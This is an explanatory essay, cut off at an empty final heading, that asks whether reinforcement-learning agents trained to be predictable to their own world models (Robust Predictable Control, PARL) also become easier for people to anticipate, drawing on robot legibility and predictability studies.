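# Whether behaviour that an AI agent's own model predicts easily is easy for people to anticipate

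## Agents trained to be easy for their own model to predict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Researchers have used it to build agents that play games, balance simulated bodies and steer simulated cars. Many agents also learn a model that predicts what will happen next, and use it to plan or practise. In a few methods, the agent earns more reward when its model predicts well, so training shifts its behaviour towards what the model can predict. Behaviour is *self-predictable* when the agent's own model predicts it well.

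People have their own reasons to want predictable machines. A pedestrian needs to know whether a car will stop. An inspector who carries out an audit, judging before or during deployment how an agent will behave, needs to know what the car will do in situations nobody has tried yet. Behaviour is *human-predictable* when a given person, with given knowledge and exposure, can forecast it correctly. Self-predictable behaviour may also be human-predictable, but that needs an argument, because the model forecasts using features it has learned, and nothing in its training ties those features to the ones people think in.

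*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes one such method in full, also called robust predictable control (RPC). RPC is a good test case because its objective directly rewards the agent for behaviour that its own model can predict. Understanding that objective requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and information theory.

### Policies, rewards and latents

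At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Eysenbach and his co-authors use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, and this section does the same. The textbook defines the *reward* as a single number, received at each step, that indicates how well the agent is doing. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a case of maximising expected utility.

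Most methods give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. One can also read γ as the chance that the episode continues at each step. With γ = 0.99, the episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts about a hundred steps on average.

A camera on a car delivers millions of bits, but lane keeping needs only a few, roughly where the car sits in its lane and which way it points. An *encoder* is a neural network that compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called the *latent*. The policy chooses its action from the latent alone. In RPC the latent normally has 50 numbers.

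A *latent dynamics model* predicts the next latent, not the next image, from the present latent and the action. *Local Motion Matters* (2026) lists the usual parts of such a system as they appear in Dreamer, a well-known family of agents: an encoder that encodes the new observation, a transition model that predicts the new latent without access to that observation, a network that predicts reward, and a *decoder* that turns latents back into images. RPC has no decoder, so no part of the system produces a picture of the model's predictions. Its latents only have to be useful for choosing actions and easy to predict.

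### Surprise, counted in bits

If a forecaster gives an event probability p and the event happens, its *surprisal* is −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprisal, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has none.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads three times in four has a lower entropy, 0.81 bits per toss, because the forecaster can usually predict the result.

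Forecasters are often wrong about the probabilities, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures what the error costs them. If p is the true distribution and q the forecast, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p / q).

A forecaster who treats the three-in-four coin as fair has an average surprisal of 1 bit per toss. With the right probabilities, the average would be 0.81 bits, which is the lowest possible. The divergence is the difference, 0.19 bits. It is zero if the forecaster's probabilities are right and positive otherwise.

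*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. If the latent is the same whatever the camera shows, the mutual information between the latent and the camera image is zero.

*Temporal Distance-aware Transition Augmentation for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its latent dynamics model by minimising the surprisal of the next latent. When the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, this amounts to minimising the squared distance between the latent the model predicts and the latent the encoder produces. The model therefore predicts well when these two latents are close in the encoder's own coordinates.

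### How Robust Predictable Control works

RPC adds a limit to the ordinary problem of maximising reward. Over an episode, the sequence of latents may carry on average at most C bits of information about the sequence of observations. The limit was meant to make agents robust. If an agent ignores 99.9% of the bits it receives, corrupting one at random will probably change nothing.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so Eysenbach and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the average of log(φ/m). Here φ is the distribution over latents that the encoder gives after seeing the observation, and m, called the prior, is any guess at the latent's distribution made without seeing the observation. For a single latent, the bound exceeds the mutual information by exactly the KL divergence between the actual overall distribution of latents and m. A better guess therefore brings the bound closer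 to the amount of information the agent uses.

Earlier work in reinforcement learning had used a fixed guess, the same standard bell curve at every step. RPC lets the latent dynamics model do the guessing, from the previous latent and the previous action. The limit on bits then turns into a charge on each step. Writing s′ for the next observation and z′ for its latent, the agent trains on the modified reward

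r + λ [ log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′) ].

Here r is the task's own reward, m(z′ | z, a) is the probability the model gave the next latent in advance, φ(z′ | s′) is the probability the encoder gives it after seeing the observation, and λ is the reward deducted per bit. The bracket, with its sign reversed, is the *information cost*, the number of bits an agent takes from an observation beyond what its latent dynamics model had predicted. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as counting all the bits in the latent, then subtracting the ones the agent had predicted.

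In a small example, the latent has two possible values. The model gives them probabilities (0.6, 0.4) before the observation arrives, and the encoder gives them (0.9, 0.1) afterwards. If the encoder then draws the more likely value, the penalty for the step is log₂(0.9/0.6), or 0.58 bits. If it draws the other, the penalty is log₂(0.1/0.4), or −2 bits. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an average penalty of 0.33 bits, which is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the model's. With a fixed, even prior of (0.5, 0.5) in place of the model's prediction, the average penalty for the same observation would be 0.53 bits. The model's prediction therefore reduces the penalty by 0.20 bits, and a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) would have reduced it by the full 0.53.

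Training adjusts the penalty weight λ automatically. The weight starts at one millionth, rises while the agent is over its limit, and falls while the agent is under it.

An agent can reduce the information it needs from its observations in three ways. The encoder can discard more of each observation, the model can get better at predicting, or the policy can change so that the agent spends its time in situations where the next latent is easy to predict. A network that classifies photographs lacks the third option because it can't influence which photographs it receives. Eysenbach and colleagues stress in the NeurIPS version of their paper that the policy, the encoder and the model all train on the same objective, so each adapts to the other two.

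This mutual adaptation is unusual. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes agents that learn almost entirely from latent futures generated by their models, and warns that such methods are highly sensitive to model errors. The usual remedy is to make the model more accurate. RPC also trains the agent to stay in the parts of the world that the model already predicts well. Curiosity methods encourage the opposite behaviour. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards an agent for improvements in its model's predictions over everything it has visited, which encourages it to seek situations that can still improve the model.

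*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more closely related. Its objective penalises mutual information between states and actions. The penalty depends on how strongly the action depends on the current state, and it is not reduced if the agent predicted that state.

The information cost measures what the observation adds to the model's forecast, so it can be zero even when the forecast is vague. If the model gives (0.5, 0.5) and the encoder, after seeing the observation, also gives (0.5, 0.5), the cost is zero, although each draw still carries a full bit of surprisal. A policy that reads its actions off such a latent acts at random without penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a related result in an appendix. If the model's forecast is always uniform and the latent is simply the action, their objective becomes maximum entropy reinforcement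 learning, a standard method that rewards agents for behaving randomly. Penalising bits therefore does not by itself make behaviour regular. Any regularity RPC produces has to come from the learned model and from a task that rewards the agent for doing something definite.

### What the compressed agents could do

The first experiments, in 2021, compared methods under the same limit on bits. On Walker, a task in which a simulated two-legged body must move forward, RPC achieved a return of 3,562 at 0.3 bits per observation. The strongest alternative, which compressed information with a recurrent network (a network with a memory of earlier steps), achieved 1,978. Two simpler methods that compressed each observation separately achieved around 530. The ranking was similar on almost all of the six tasks, and the gaps were largest when the bit limit was tightest.

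The latents shrank as well. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, an agent with no limit on bits used all 50 coordinates of its latent. With a limit of 10 bits the agent used 10 of them, and with 0.3 bits it used 2. A coordinate counts as used when the encoder's value for it departs from the model's forecast, so a coordinate that the model predicts perfectly isn't counted, however much the policy may depend on it. The figure of 2 therefore includes only the coordinates that give the agent information its model didn't predict. An auditor would much rather inspect two numbers than fifty, but other coordinates may also matter for what the agent does, and the result doesn't show what the two stand for.

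Several experiments tested whether the model's predictions could replace missing observations. Eysenbach and colleagues deleted each observation with some probability between 0 and 1 and used the latent dynamics model to fill the gaps. None of the agents had been trained with missing observations. All the methods performed about equally well when nothing was deleted. As more observations were deleted, RPC kept more of its reward than the alternatives, including ordinary agents for which the researchers had trained a separate predictive model afterwards. On HalfCheetah, the model's predictions without further observations also stayed close to the actual latents over time, at least for the six coordinates that varied most.

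Eysenbach and colleagues also trained RPC to push an object to a goal with a robot arm, using a latent of only three numbers. They then searched for, and quickly found, a single starting latent from which the policy and the model could complete the task by running for 100 steps without observations. On three other tasks, this kind of search, using one or two latents, learned much faster than a new agent trained from scratch, although the new agent eventually overtook it on the hardest task.

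The same paper proves a bound on how much an agent can lose by acting blind. Let R_max be the highest return that any course of events could yield, and C the limit on bits per episode. Then an agent that acts on its model's predictions alone earns, in expectation, at most

R_max √(C/2)

less than the same agent with its observations. The proof treats the sighted agent and the blind one as two distributions over possible histories. The KL divergence between them is just the total information cost, and a standard inequality (Pinsker's) turns a small divergence into a small difference in expected return.

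The theorem is useful, but it gives no meaningful guarantee for the agents in the experiments. Once C reaches 2, the permitted loss is as large as the highest possible return, so the bound rules nothing out. According to an appendix, when γ = 0.99 the information cost must stay below 0.02 nats per step, or about 0.03 bits, to avoid this. The Walker agent was allowed ten times as much. At that rate, the theorem guarantees only that acting blind will lower the return by less than about three times the best possible return. The evidence that RPC's agents act well on their own predictions is therefore experimental, and it comes from a handful of simulated tasks.

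*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) independently checks some of that evidence. It compares the original RPC code and its own reimplementation with soft actor-critic on six movement tasks, with 20 random seeds for each. Soft actor-critic is the standard algorithm on which RPC builds, and it does not penalise the use of information.

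| Task | RPC, original code | RPC, reimplemented | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 951 | 940 | 962 |
| Cheetah Run | 636 | 772 | 811 |
| Hopper Stand | 476 | 568 | 683 |
| Quadruped Walk | 598 | 842 | 738 |
| Humanoid Walk | 2 | 53 | 317 |
| H1 Walk (a humanoid robot) | 34 | 26 | 85 |

Penalising the use of bits lowers performance almost not at all on the easy walking task. On the two humanoid tasks, which involve around twenty joints, RPC mostly fails to learn to walk. You et al. attribute this to policies acting on too little information about the state. They have a rival method to promote, but their explanation agrees with Eysenbach et al., who had already conceded that policies using few bits will often earn less reward on the task they train on, and that this limitation is probably impossible to remove.

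The robustness result held up better in the reimplementation. With the robot's mass halved, the reimplemented RPC kept 74% of its reward on average and soft actor-critic kept 70%. With the mass increased by half, they kept 79% and 73%.

### Overtaking, following and walking

The informative experiments for forecasting these agents are those in which Eysenbach and colleagues examined how the compressed policies behaved.

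Two of them used a driving simulator. In one, the agent earned reward for driving as fast as possible without hitting anything, and could overtake by pulling into the oncoming lane. Early versions crashed often, so the researchers added a penalty of 50 for each crash. Agents with fewer bits overtook fewer cars. Overtaking requires fresh and precise information about where the other cars are, and a tightly limited agent has too few bits for that.

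In the other driving task, the agent had to stay in its lane, and its reward rose with the tenth power of the distance covered, a reward designed to encourage aggressive driving. An agent limited to 0.1 bits still hung back, keeping more than 30 metres from other cars. This avoided the rise in bits per observation that occurred whenever another car was within 15 metres.

These examples make people hopeful because a passenger could describe the compressed driver in a sentence (it seldom overtakes and it keeps its distance) and use that description to make forecasts that would probably come true. But driving close to other cars is hard for both the agent's model and people to predict, so in traffic, an agent that avoids it becomes easier for both to predict. The passenger's description also would not help much in guessing when the car will brake, or how hard.

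The link to human prediction is less clear for walking. Eysenbach and colleagues report that a walking agent needs many more bits each time a foot touches the ground, and that a compressed policy therefore takes bigger steps to take fewer of them. Longer strides may not make the agent's next movement any easier for an onlooker to predict.

You and colleagues offer a hint that these agents may not be easy for people to anticipate. They showed pictures of the gaits that different agents had learned on Walker Walk. In their judgement, RPC's movements did not follow a "clear, repetitive pattern", though soft actor-critic's were even more erratic. Their own method produced a regular cycle of four phases: legs together, left leg up, forward, right leg through. It rewards an agent directly for actions that a second network can predict, so it is related to methods that lower an agent's entropy rate,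 which is the average uncertainty per step about what the agent will do next, given its past.

This is some evidence, though not strong, that an agent's behaviour can be easy for its own latent dynamics model to predict and still look irregular to people. The judgement is based on pictures from a single task and was made by researchers with a competing method. Their predictor is also given the latent from after the action as well as the one from before, an advantage no bystander has.

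Eysenbach and colleagues write that an agent which minimises bits will seek out states with predictable dynamics, so that its behaviour "will be easier to model". This is close to true by design for the agent's own model, and the experiments with missing observations support it. That people will also find the behaviour easier to predict is a conjecture. The paper and its appendices report returns, bits, cars overtaken, following distances and resistance to several kinds of disturbance, but no test of whether people can predict what a compressed agent will do next better than they can for an uncompressed one.

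## What it means for a person to anticipate an agent

To test whether people can anticipate a compressed agent better than an uncompressed one, a researcher has to decide who makes the forecast, what they forecast, what they know beforehand, and how much of the agent's behaviour they have already seen. These choices matter because a passenger who has ridden in the lane-keeping car for a month may know that it keeps its distance from traffic, while a pedestrian who meets it for the first time does not.

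One can write a person's forecast in the same form as a model's, as a probability p_H(y | k, e). Here H is the person, k is what they know beforehand (such as the agent's goal or the layout of the room), e is the behaviour they have watched so far, and y is what they are trying to forecast. That could be the agent's next action, its whole path, its goal, or what it will do in a new situation. Surprisal can then be defined for a person just as it is for a model. People rarely report a full set of probabilities, so researchers count correct guesses, time those guesses, or collect ratings.

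The same behaviour can be easy to anticipate for one choice of k and y but hard for another. Researchers have named four of these cases.

### Two cups on a table

Suppose a robot hand starts at the edge of a table. Two cups stand 60 cm ahead of it, one 10 cm left of centre and the other 10 cm right, and the hand is going to pick up the right-hand cup. It can move straight to the cup or take a detour through a point 15 cm right of centre and 30 cm ahead.

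A person who is told which cup a robot will take will picture a path to it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Most people presumably picture something like a straight line, so a direct path is more predictable than an indirect one.

If the person isn't told the goal, they have to watch the hand and work out which cup it will take. Motion is *legible* if they can do this quickly and confidently. The direct path is not very legible, because its first half would also make sense as the start of a reach for the left-hand cup. The detour is an odd way to fetch the right-hand cup, but it would be a much odder way to fetch the left-hand one, so the person can infer the goal early.

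Dragan and colleagues argued that predictability and legibility are different properties of motion and often conflict, though roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible when an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the robot's path. When two possible goals are close together, a robot may have to move in a less expected way to make its goal clear.

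*Explicability* is more forgiving, because the observer may have several acceptable plans in mind. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write Π_H for the set of plans the observer expects and D(π, π′) for the distance between two plans. The explicability of a plan π then rises with

−min D(π, π′), taken over all π′ in Π_H.

How far a path departs from an observer's expectations depends only on the nearest plan they expect. The distance between two paths, D, is the widest sideways gap between them. For an observer who expects only the direct path, the detour is 10 cm off. Another observer might think the robot could also go wide to avoid knocking over the left-hand cup, passing 13 cm right of centre. For them, the detour is only 2 cm from a path they would accept.

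Sreedharan and colleagues use "predictability" in a different sense from Dragan. Their score is higher when the observer can see fewer ways for the robot to finish its plan. A related measure, t-predictability, concerns how well people can forecast the rest of a plan after its first t steps. If a robot begins a strange plan that can be finished in only one way, the rest is easy to forecast even though the plan still looks wrong. The experiments below use Dragan's sense of the word.

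*Simulatability*, a term from research on interpretable machine learning, is a person's ability to reproduce a system's output from its input. If f(x) is the system's output for input x and h(x) is the person's answer, one can measure it as

Pr[ h(x) = f(x) ], over a set of test inputs x.

For the robot, the input might be a photograph of the table and the instruction to fetch the right-hand cup, and the person might have to pick the robot's path from several videos. The path need not look sensible, since someone who has learned that the robot always makes an absurd detour could get every answer right. Simulatability on new inputs is probably the closest of these measures to what an inspector needs.

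### An observer who expects efficiency

To plan predictable or legible motion, a robot needs a model of what its observer expects. The usual model comes from psychology. Infants show surprise when an action makes no sense as a way of reaching its goal, and psychologists have proposed that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently (the *principle of rational action*). People seem to expect the same of robots.

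Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this principle into a formula. Let C[ξ] be the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low when it follows a path ξ. In their main examples C is half the squared speed, added up over the motion, and the cheapest path is then a straight line at constant speed. An observer would not be astonished by a path that was very slightly worse than the best one. The model therefore allows inefficient paths but makes them exponentially less likely:

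P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]).

This is the *noisy-rational observer*, who expects the robot to be efficient, give or take some error. The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects, among all distributions with the same average cost, the one that requires the fewest other assumptions. The predictability score of a path ξ is exp(−C[ξ]).

Legibility takes one more step, because the observer has to infer the goal. Suppose the hand started at S and has reached Q, and let V_G(Q) be the lowest cost of getting from Q to a goal G. By Bayes' rule, and with an approximation that is exact when the cost is quadratic, the observer's probability for G is

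P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before anything moved. The rest compares the cheapest way of reaching G that includes the path so far with the cheapest way from the start. If the hand has already gone far out of its way for a given cup, that cup becomes improbable. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole motion:

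Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early on because a clear hint is more useful at the beginning than when the hand is already touching the cup.

The two cups show how the scores can differ. Suppose C is the length of the path in units of 5 cm, and the observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to take either cup. The direct path is 60.8 cm long and the detour is 64.0 cm. The extra length makes the detour about half as likely as the direct path to an observer who knows the goal, but the detour is much more informative to one who doesn't. Halfway along the direct path, the hand is 30.4 cm from the right-hand cup and 33.5 cm from the left-hand one, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 65%. At the widest point of the detour, the distances are 30.4 cm and 39.1 cm, and the probability is 85%.

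These numbers depend heavily on the observer. Suppose another person watches the same two paths but expects the robot to be much more exact, with one unit of cost for every centimetre. Halfway along the direct path, this person already gives the right-hand cup a 96% probability, and they consider the detour only 4% as likely as the direct path. For them, taking the detour makes the robot much less predictable and its goal hardly any clearer.

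### What people made of the paths

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the conflict between predictability and legibility on 432 people recruited online. Each participant watched a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human actor reach for one of two nearby objects. The actor's head was out of frame so that participants couldn't use gaze as a clue. Each character had two paths, one more predictable and the other more legible according to the formulas. For HERB the differences were modest. Its more predictable path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its more legible path scored 0.42 and 0.67.

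One set of participants knew the goal. They imagined the path they expected and drew it, then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. The path designed to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one. Other participants did not know the goal and stopped a video as soon as they thought they knew it. They were scored on a scale that rewarded early correct answers and gave nothing for wrong ones. The legible path scored 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

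These results show that legible and predictable paths can conflict, but they are not strong evidence that the conflict is large. It is clearest for the dot. For the human actor, Dragan and Srinivasa report that the predictable path matched expectations better, but their printed p-value of 0.28 would not support this and may be a misprint. The legible path also helped less with the human actor than with the dot or HERB. For HERB, people found the legible path at least as expected as the predictable one.

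To find out why, the researchers asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for the object. Each person described a different path, for a different reason. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another thought a robot would be more careful than a human, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support. None of these expectations was unreasonable, but a single cost function could not describe them all, so the robot would have to learn five cost functions to be predictable to each person.

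The model also fails when motion becomes too strange. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa had a computer search for paths with ever higher legibility scores. In some scenes the score kept rising without limit as the path swung wider. They therefore capped the cost of a path and tested seven caps, with 297 usable responses. Legibility to people rose until the cap reached 40, then stopped rising. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a dot's path. They were less confident about the goal, and less often right, with a cap of 320 than with a cap of 40. They were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

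The noisy-rational observer cannot conclude that none of the listed goals explains the robot's behaviour, because its probabilities for those goals must add up to one. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a later formulation in which the observer also holds a vague extra hypothesis, which gains probability when none of the specific ones fit. Without that hypothesis, a model of human expectations that works for ordinary behaviour may give confident but wrong answers about behaviour that people find bizarre.

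Videos are a poor substitute for working beside a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people took 33% less time to identify the cup with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. Legible motion did not make the whole task significantly quicker, partly because some people glanced back to check their guess.

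Afterwards, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable. Some described the predictable path as inefficient, although it was the more efficient of the two. When 16 people online compared the same motions with their own expectations, without having to guess a cup, about 70% chose the predictable one. Dragan and colleagues conclude that the participants had rationalised, deciding in hindsight that they would have expected the motion that was easier to work with. A study that asked people afterwards how predictable a compressed agent had seemed could have the same problem. Asking them to commit to a forecast before the agent moves is safer.

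### How much watching helps

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa measured how seeing a robot move changes people's predictions of its motion. They asked 25 people to imagine how the robot, HERB, would reach for a bottle, then showed them three clearly different paths and asked which one matched their expectation. An answer was correct if it was the path HERB would take, so this is close to a test of simulatability. Everyone took the test twice, and between the two tests they watched 13 example reaches and tried to learn from them.

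People's accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. They did best, at 84%, in situations they had seen in the examples. They did not improve at all for bottle positions at the edge of the table area, which the examples had left out. This is discouraging for audits, where untried situations matter most.

The researchers then changed the robot's cost function so that it moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, roughly the opposite of what people do. Another 24 people took the test. Their accuracy began at 34%, no better than guessing, and reached 48%. Some of these tests included the path HERB would have taken under the original cost function as an option. Even after the examples, more people chose that path than the real one. Raising the number of examples to 21 or 29 did not help, and with 29 accuracy fell.

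A single fixed rule generated all of these unnatural motions, and a computer running the same optimiser could have predicted each one. People did no better than chance before seeing any examples and got barely half right afterwards. HERB had no latent dynamics model, so this result is not direct evidence about RPC, but it does show that behaviour can be easy for a machine to predict and hard for people, even with practice.

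Practice also affected how much people trusted the robot. After the natural examples, they rated their confidence in their own predictions at 5.8 out of 7. In a separate test, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they thought safe. After watching examples, they moved about 19 cm closer, and half of them ended up too close.

### Where the observer enters the formula

Robotics researchers still use these definitions. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, make predictability and legibility the two halves of what they call behavioural intelligibility, one of three requirements for trustworthy robots. They write predictability as

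(1/N) log p_H(path | goal, context),

where N is the number of steps and p_H is a model of human expectations. With its sign reversed, this is the person's average surprisal per step. That puts it in the same units as the agent's own predictions. The matching term in RPC's modified reward is log m(z′ | z, a).

The two expressions look alike, but p_H describes what a person expects of movements they can see, while m describes what the agent's model predicts about latents that nobody sees. Unlike the human measures, self-predictability is defined without reference to an observer.

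| Measure | What the forecaster has | What they forecast or judge | Where the observer enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | the goal | the path | the expected cost C, or p_H |
| Legibility | the path so far | the goal | C and the prior P(G) |
| Explicability | the plan | whether it is near an expected plan | the expected plans Π_H and the distance D |
| Simulatability | the input | the output | the person's answer h(x) |
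| Self-predictability | the present latent and action | the next latent | nowhere |

If a child takes an engineer's place beside the robot, any of the first four values may change, but the last cannot change as long as the robot behaves the same way.

Researchers therefore have to estimate p_H. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations of how people want the robot to move and fitting a distribution to them. While the robot runs, each movement that people correct, interrupt or allow to finish gives further evidence. They warn that these estimates are proxies that depend on who was sampled, and recommend checking them against how accurately people anticipate the robot.

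Other recent studies differ mainly in what people are meant to anticipate. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) concerns a robot that meets people in a hallway. Its hypothesis is that people will do better when the robot makes clear which side it will pass on than when it makes its destination clear. This is sensible, since a person trying to avoid a collision has little need to know the robot's destination.

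*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legible motion to a robot arm that a person and a computer steer together. In simulation, the researchers paused the arm midway to question people about it, but they did not pause the physical arm because that would have disrupted the task and raised safety risks. The 15 people who used the physical arm instead rated how intuitive the robot was and how well they and the robot had worked together. The tea experiment gives some reason to be wary of treating such ratings as evidence of anticipation.

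A robot can also announce what it is about to do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares expressive movement with lights, text and sound as ways of showing a robot's intent. A light that signals a left turn can help a bystander predict where the robot will go without changing how it drives or how well its own model predicts the drive.

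## The argument that self-predictable behaviour helps people, premise by premise

The formula for self-predictability does not include the observer. This would hardly matter if some behaviour were simple enough for anyone to predict, and the hope is that compressed agents will come to behave this simply. The strongest version of the argument is as follows.

1. An agent that takes few bits from its observations reacts to fewer details of its surroundings.
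2. An agent that reacts to fewer details follows fewer distinct courses.
3. Fewer courses are easier for any observer to forecast.
4. Easier forecasts make audits better.

The argument is attractive because none of its premises involves latents, the features in which the agent's model makes its forecasts. If the premises hold, nobody needs to read those features, because the simplicity is in the behaviour, where everyone can see it. But the later premises are weaker than the earlier ones.

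### Few bits and few details

A limit on bits restricts what an agent can react to. One of the driving agents trained with RPC had 0.1 bits per observation. That is enough for a single yes-or-no signal that is "yes" about once in 77 observations, but too little to track the speed of every car nearby.

The limit applies to an average, though, and reacting to a rare signal adds little to that average. Within the same 0.1 bits, the agent could react to more than 500 different events if each occurred independently once in 100,000 observations. An agent with few bits may therefore react to a great many rare events, even though it reacts to few common ones.

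Reacting to details that the model predicted also uses no bits. For everyday behaviour, these exceptions barely weaken the argument, because an agent with few bits still mostly ignores unexpected details, which is all the argument requires at this stage.

### Steady behaviour can take information

It seems to follow that such an agent will do fewer different things. A driver who ignores the traffic, for example, can't respond differently to each pattern of traffic. But agents also use information to stay on course.

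Suppose that every second a gust of wind pushes each of two cars 10 cm to the left or right, at random. The first car steers back to the centre of its lane before the next gust. This takes one bit of information per second, because the correction depends on which way the wind pushed the car. The second car never corrects its course, so it needs no information. After 100 seconds, the first car is within 10 cm of the centre, where any passenger would have expected it. The second is typically about a metre away and may well have left its lane. In this case, the car that uses more information is easier to forecast.

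Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, leave bits aside and penalise variety in the agent's courses directly. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL (PARL), looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ ] − k · h.

The first term is the ordinary expected reward, h is the entropy rate of the states the agent passes through, and k sets how much reward to trade for a lower entropy rate. When the next state depends only on the present one, h is the average, over the states the agent visits, of a *local entropy*

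l(x) = −Σ_y P_π(x, y) log P_π(x, y),

where P_π(x, y) is the probability that an agent with policy π moves from state x to state y.

The local entropy can't serve as an ordinary reward, because it changes whenever the policy changes. PARL replaces it with a surrogate that depends only on the state x and the action u:

s(x, u) = −Σ_y P(x, u, y) log P(x, u, y).

The surrogate measures uncertainty about what an action will lead to, but not about which action the agent will choose. If a robot tosses a coin at every junction to choose between two dry corridors, the result of each choice is certain and the surrogate is zero, although an onlooker has one bit of uncertainty at each junction. RPC similarly does little to penalise random choices.

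The surrogate equals the local entropy for a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy minimises the average surrogate, and that any deterministic policy that does so also minimises the true entropy rate. The second result holds because the average surrogate never exceeds the true entropy rate, so no policy can have a lower true rate than the deterministic policy with the lowest surrogate. The guarantee doesn't cover random policies that are only locally optimal.

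The true probabilities are unknown, so PARL trains a network to predict the next state and estimates the entropy from the network's squared error. A movement counts as predictable if the network's prediction is close to what happened. Unlike RPC's model, this network predicts states such as positions, speeds and joint angles. People can at least see these, so PARL's measure of predictability starts closer to a human observer's than RPC's does.

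The entropy rate still leaves out something that matters to people, because it measures only uncertainty about the next step. In the example with the gusts, both cars have an entropy rate of one bit per second, since given where either car is now, the only uncertainty is the direction of the next gust. But the passenger's forecast for 100 seconds ahead is very good for one car and poor for the other.

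### What happened to the variety

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also measured the entropy rates of RPC agents, and these measurements are fairly direct evidence on whether fewer bits mean less variety. They compared RPC at two limits with PARL and with DDPG, an ordinary algorithm that penalises neither bits nor variety. Entropy rates for continuous quantities can be negative, and a lower rate always means more predictable behaviour.

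| Task | DDPG | RPC, 5 bits | RPC, 2 bits | PARL (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged body) | 4.14 | 1.92 | 1.81 | −0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.84 | 2.55 | 2.94 | −0.02 |
| Hopper (a one-legged body) | 0.89 | 1.19 | 0.98 | −4.28 |

RPC had a lower entropy rate than DDPG on two of the three tasks, but not on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the agents' behaviour varied more under the tighter limit than under the looser one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison qualitative because RPC doesn't train for a low entropy rate, and they trained only five agents per setting. Still, taking fewer bits usually seems to reduce variety, but not always.

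PARL has by far the lowest figures, as expected, since it trains agents to lower them. These simulators are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the surrogate is zero for every policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that PARL would have no effect on these tasks if its model were perfect. It has an effect only because its network makes mistakes, and the agents learn to move in ways that the network predicts correctly. A low "entropy rate" on these tasks therefore means only that an agent is self-predictable.

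The movements did become more uniform. In the paths that Jarne Ornia and colleagues plotted, agents trained with PARL kept to a much smaller range of positions and angles than agents trained with PPO, the standard algorithm this version of PARL builds on. The difference was clearest on Walker and Ant. A mild penalty reduced reward little or not at all. A heavy one (k = 0.5) cut Ant's reward from 3,014 to 1,218, although its episodes lasted longer.

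The best support for the hopeful argument comes from two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to get past moving obstacles. It can dodge them, or first flip a switch that stops them but lowers its reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. Agents trained with PPO dodge, while PARL agents flip the switch and then move freely. In the other, part of the floor is slippery, and an agent that enters it has a 35% chance of spinning round at random. PARL agents consistently go around it. Almost anybody would find it easier to predict where the PARL agents will go next.

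### The highway and the roundabout

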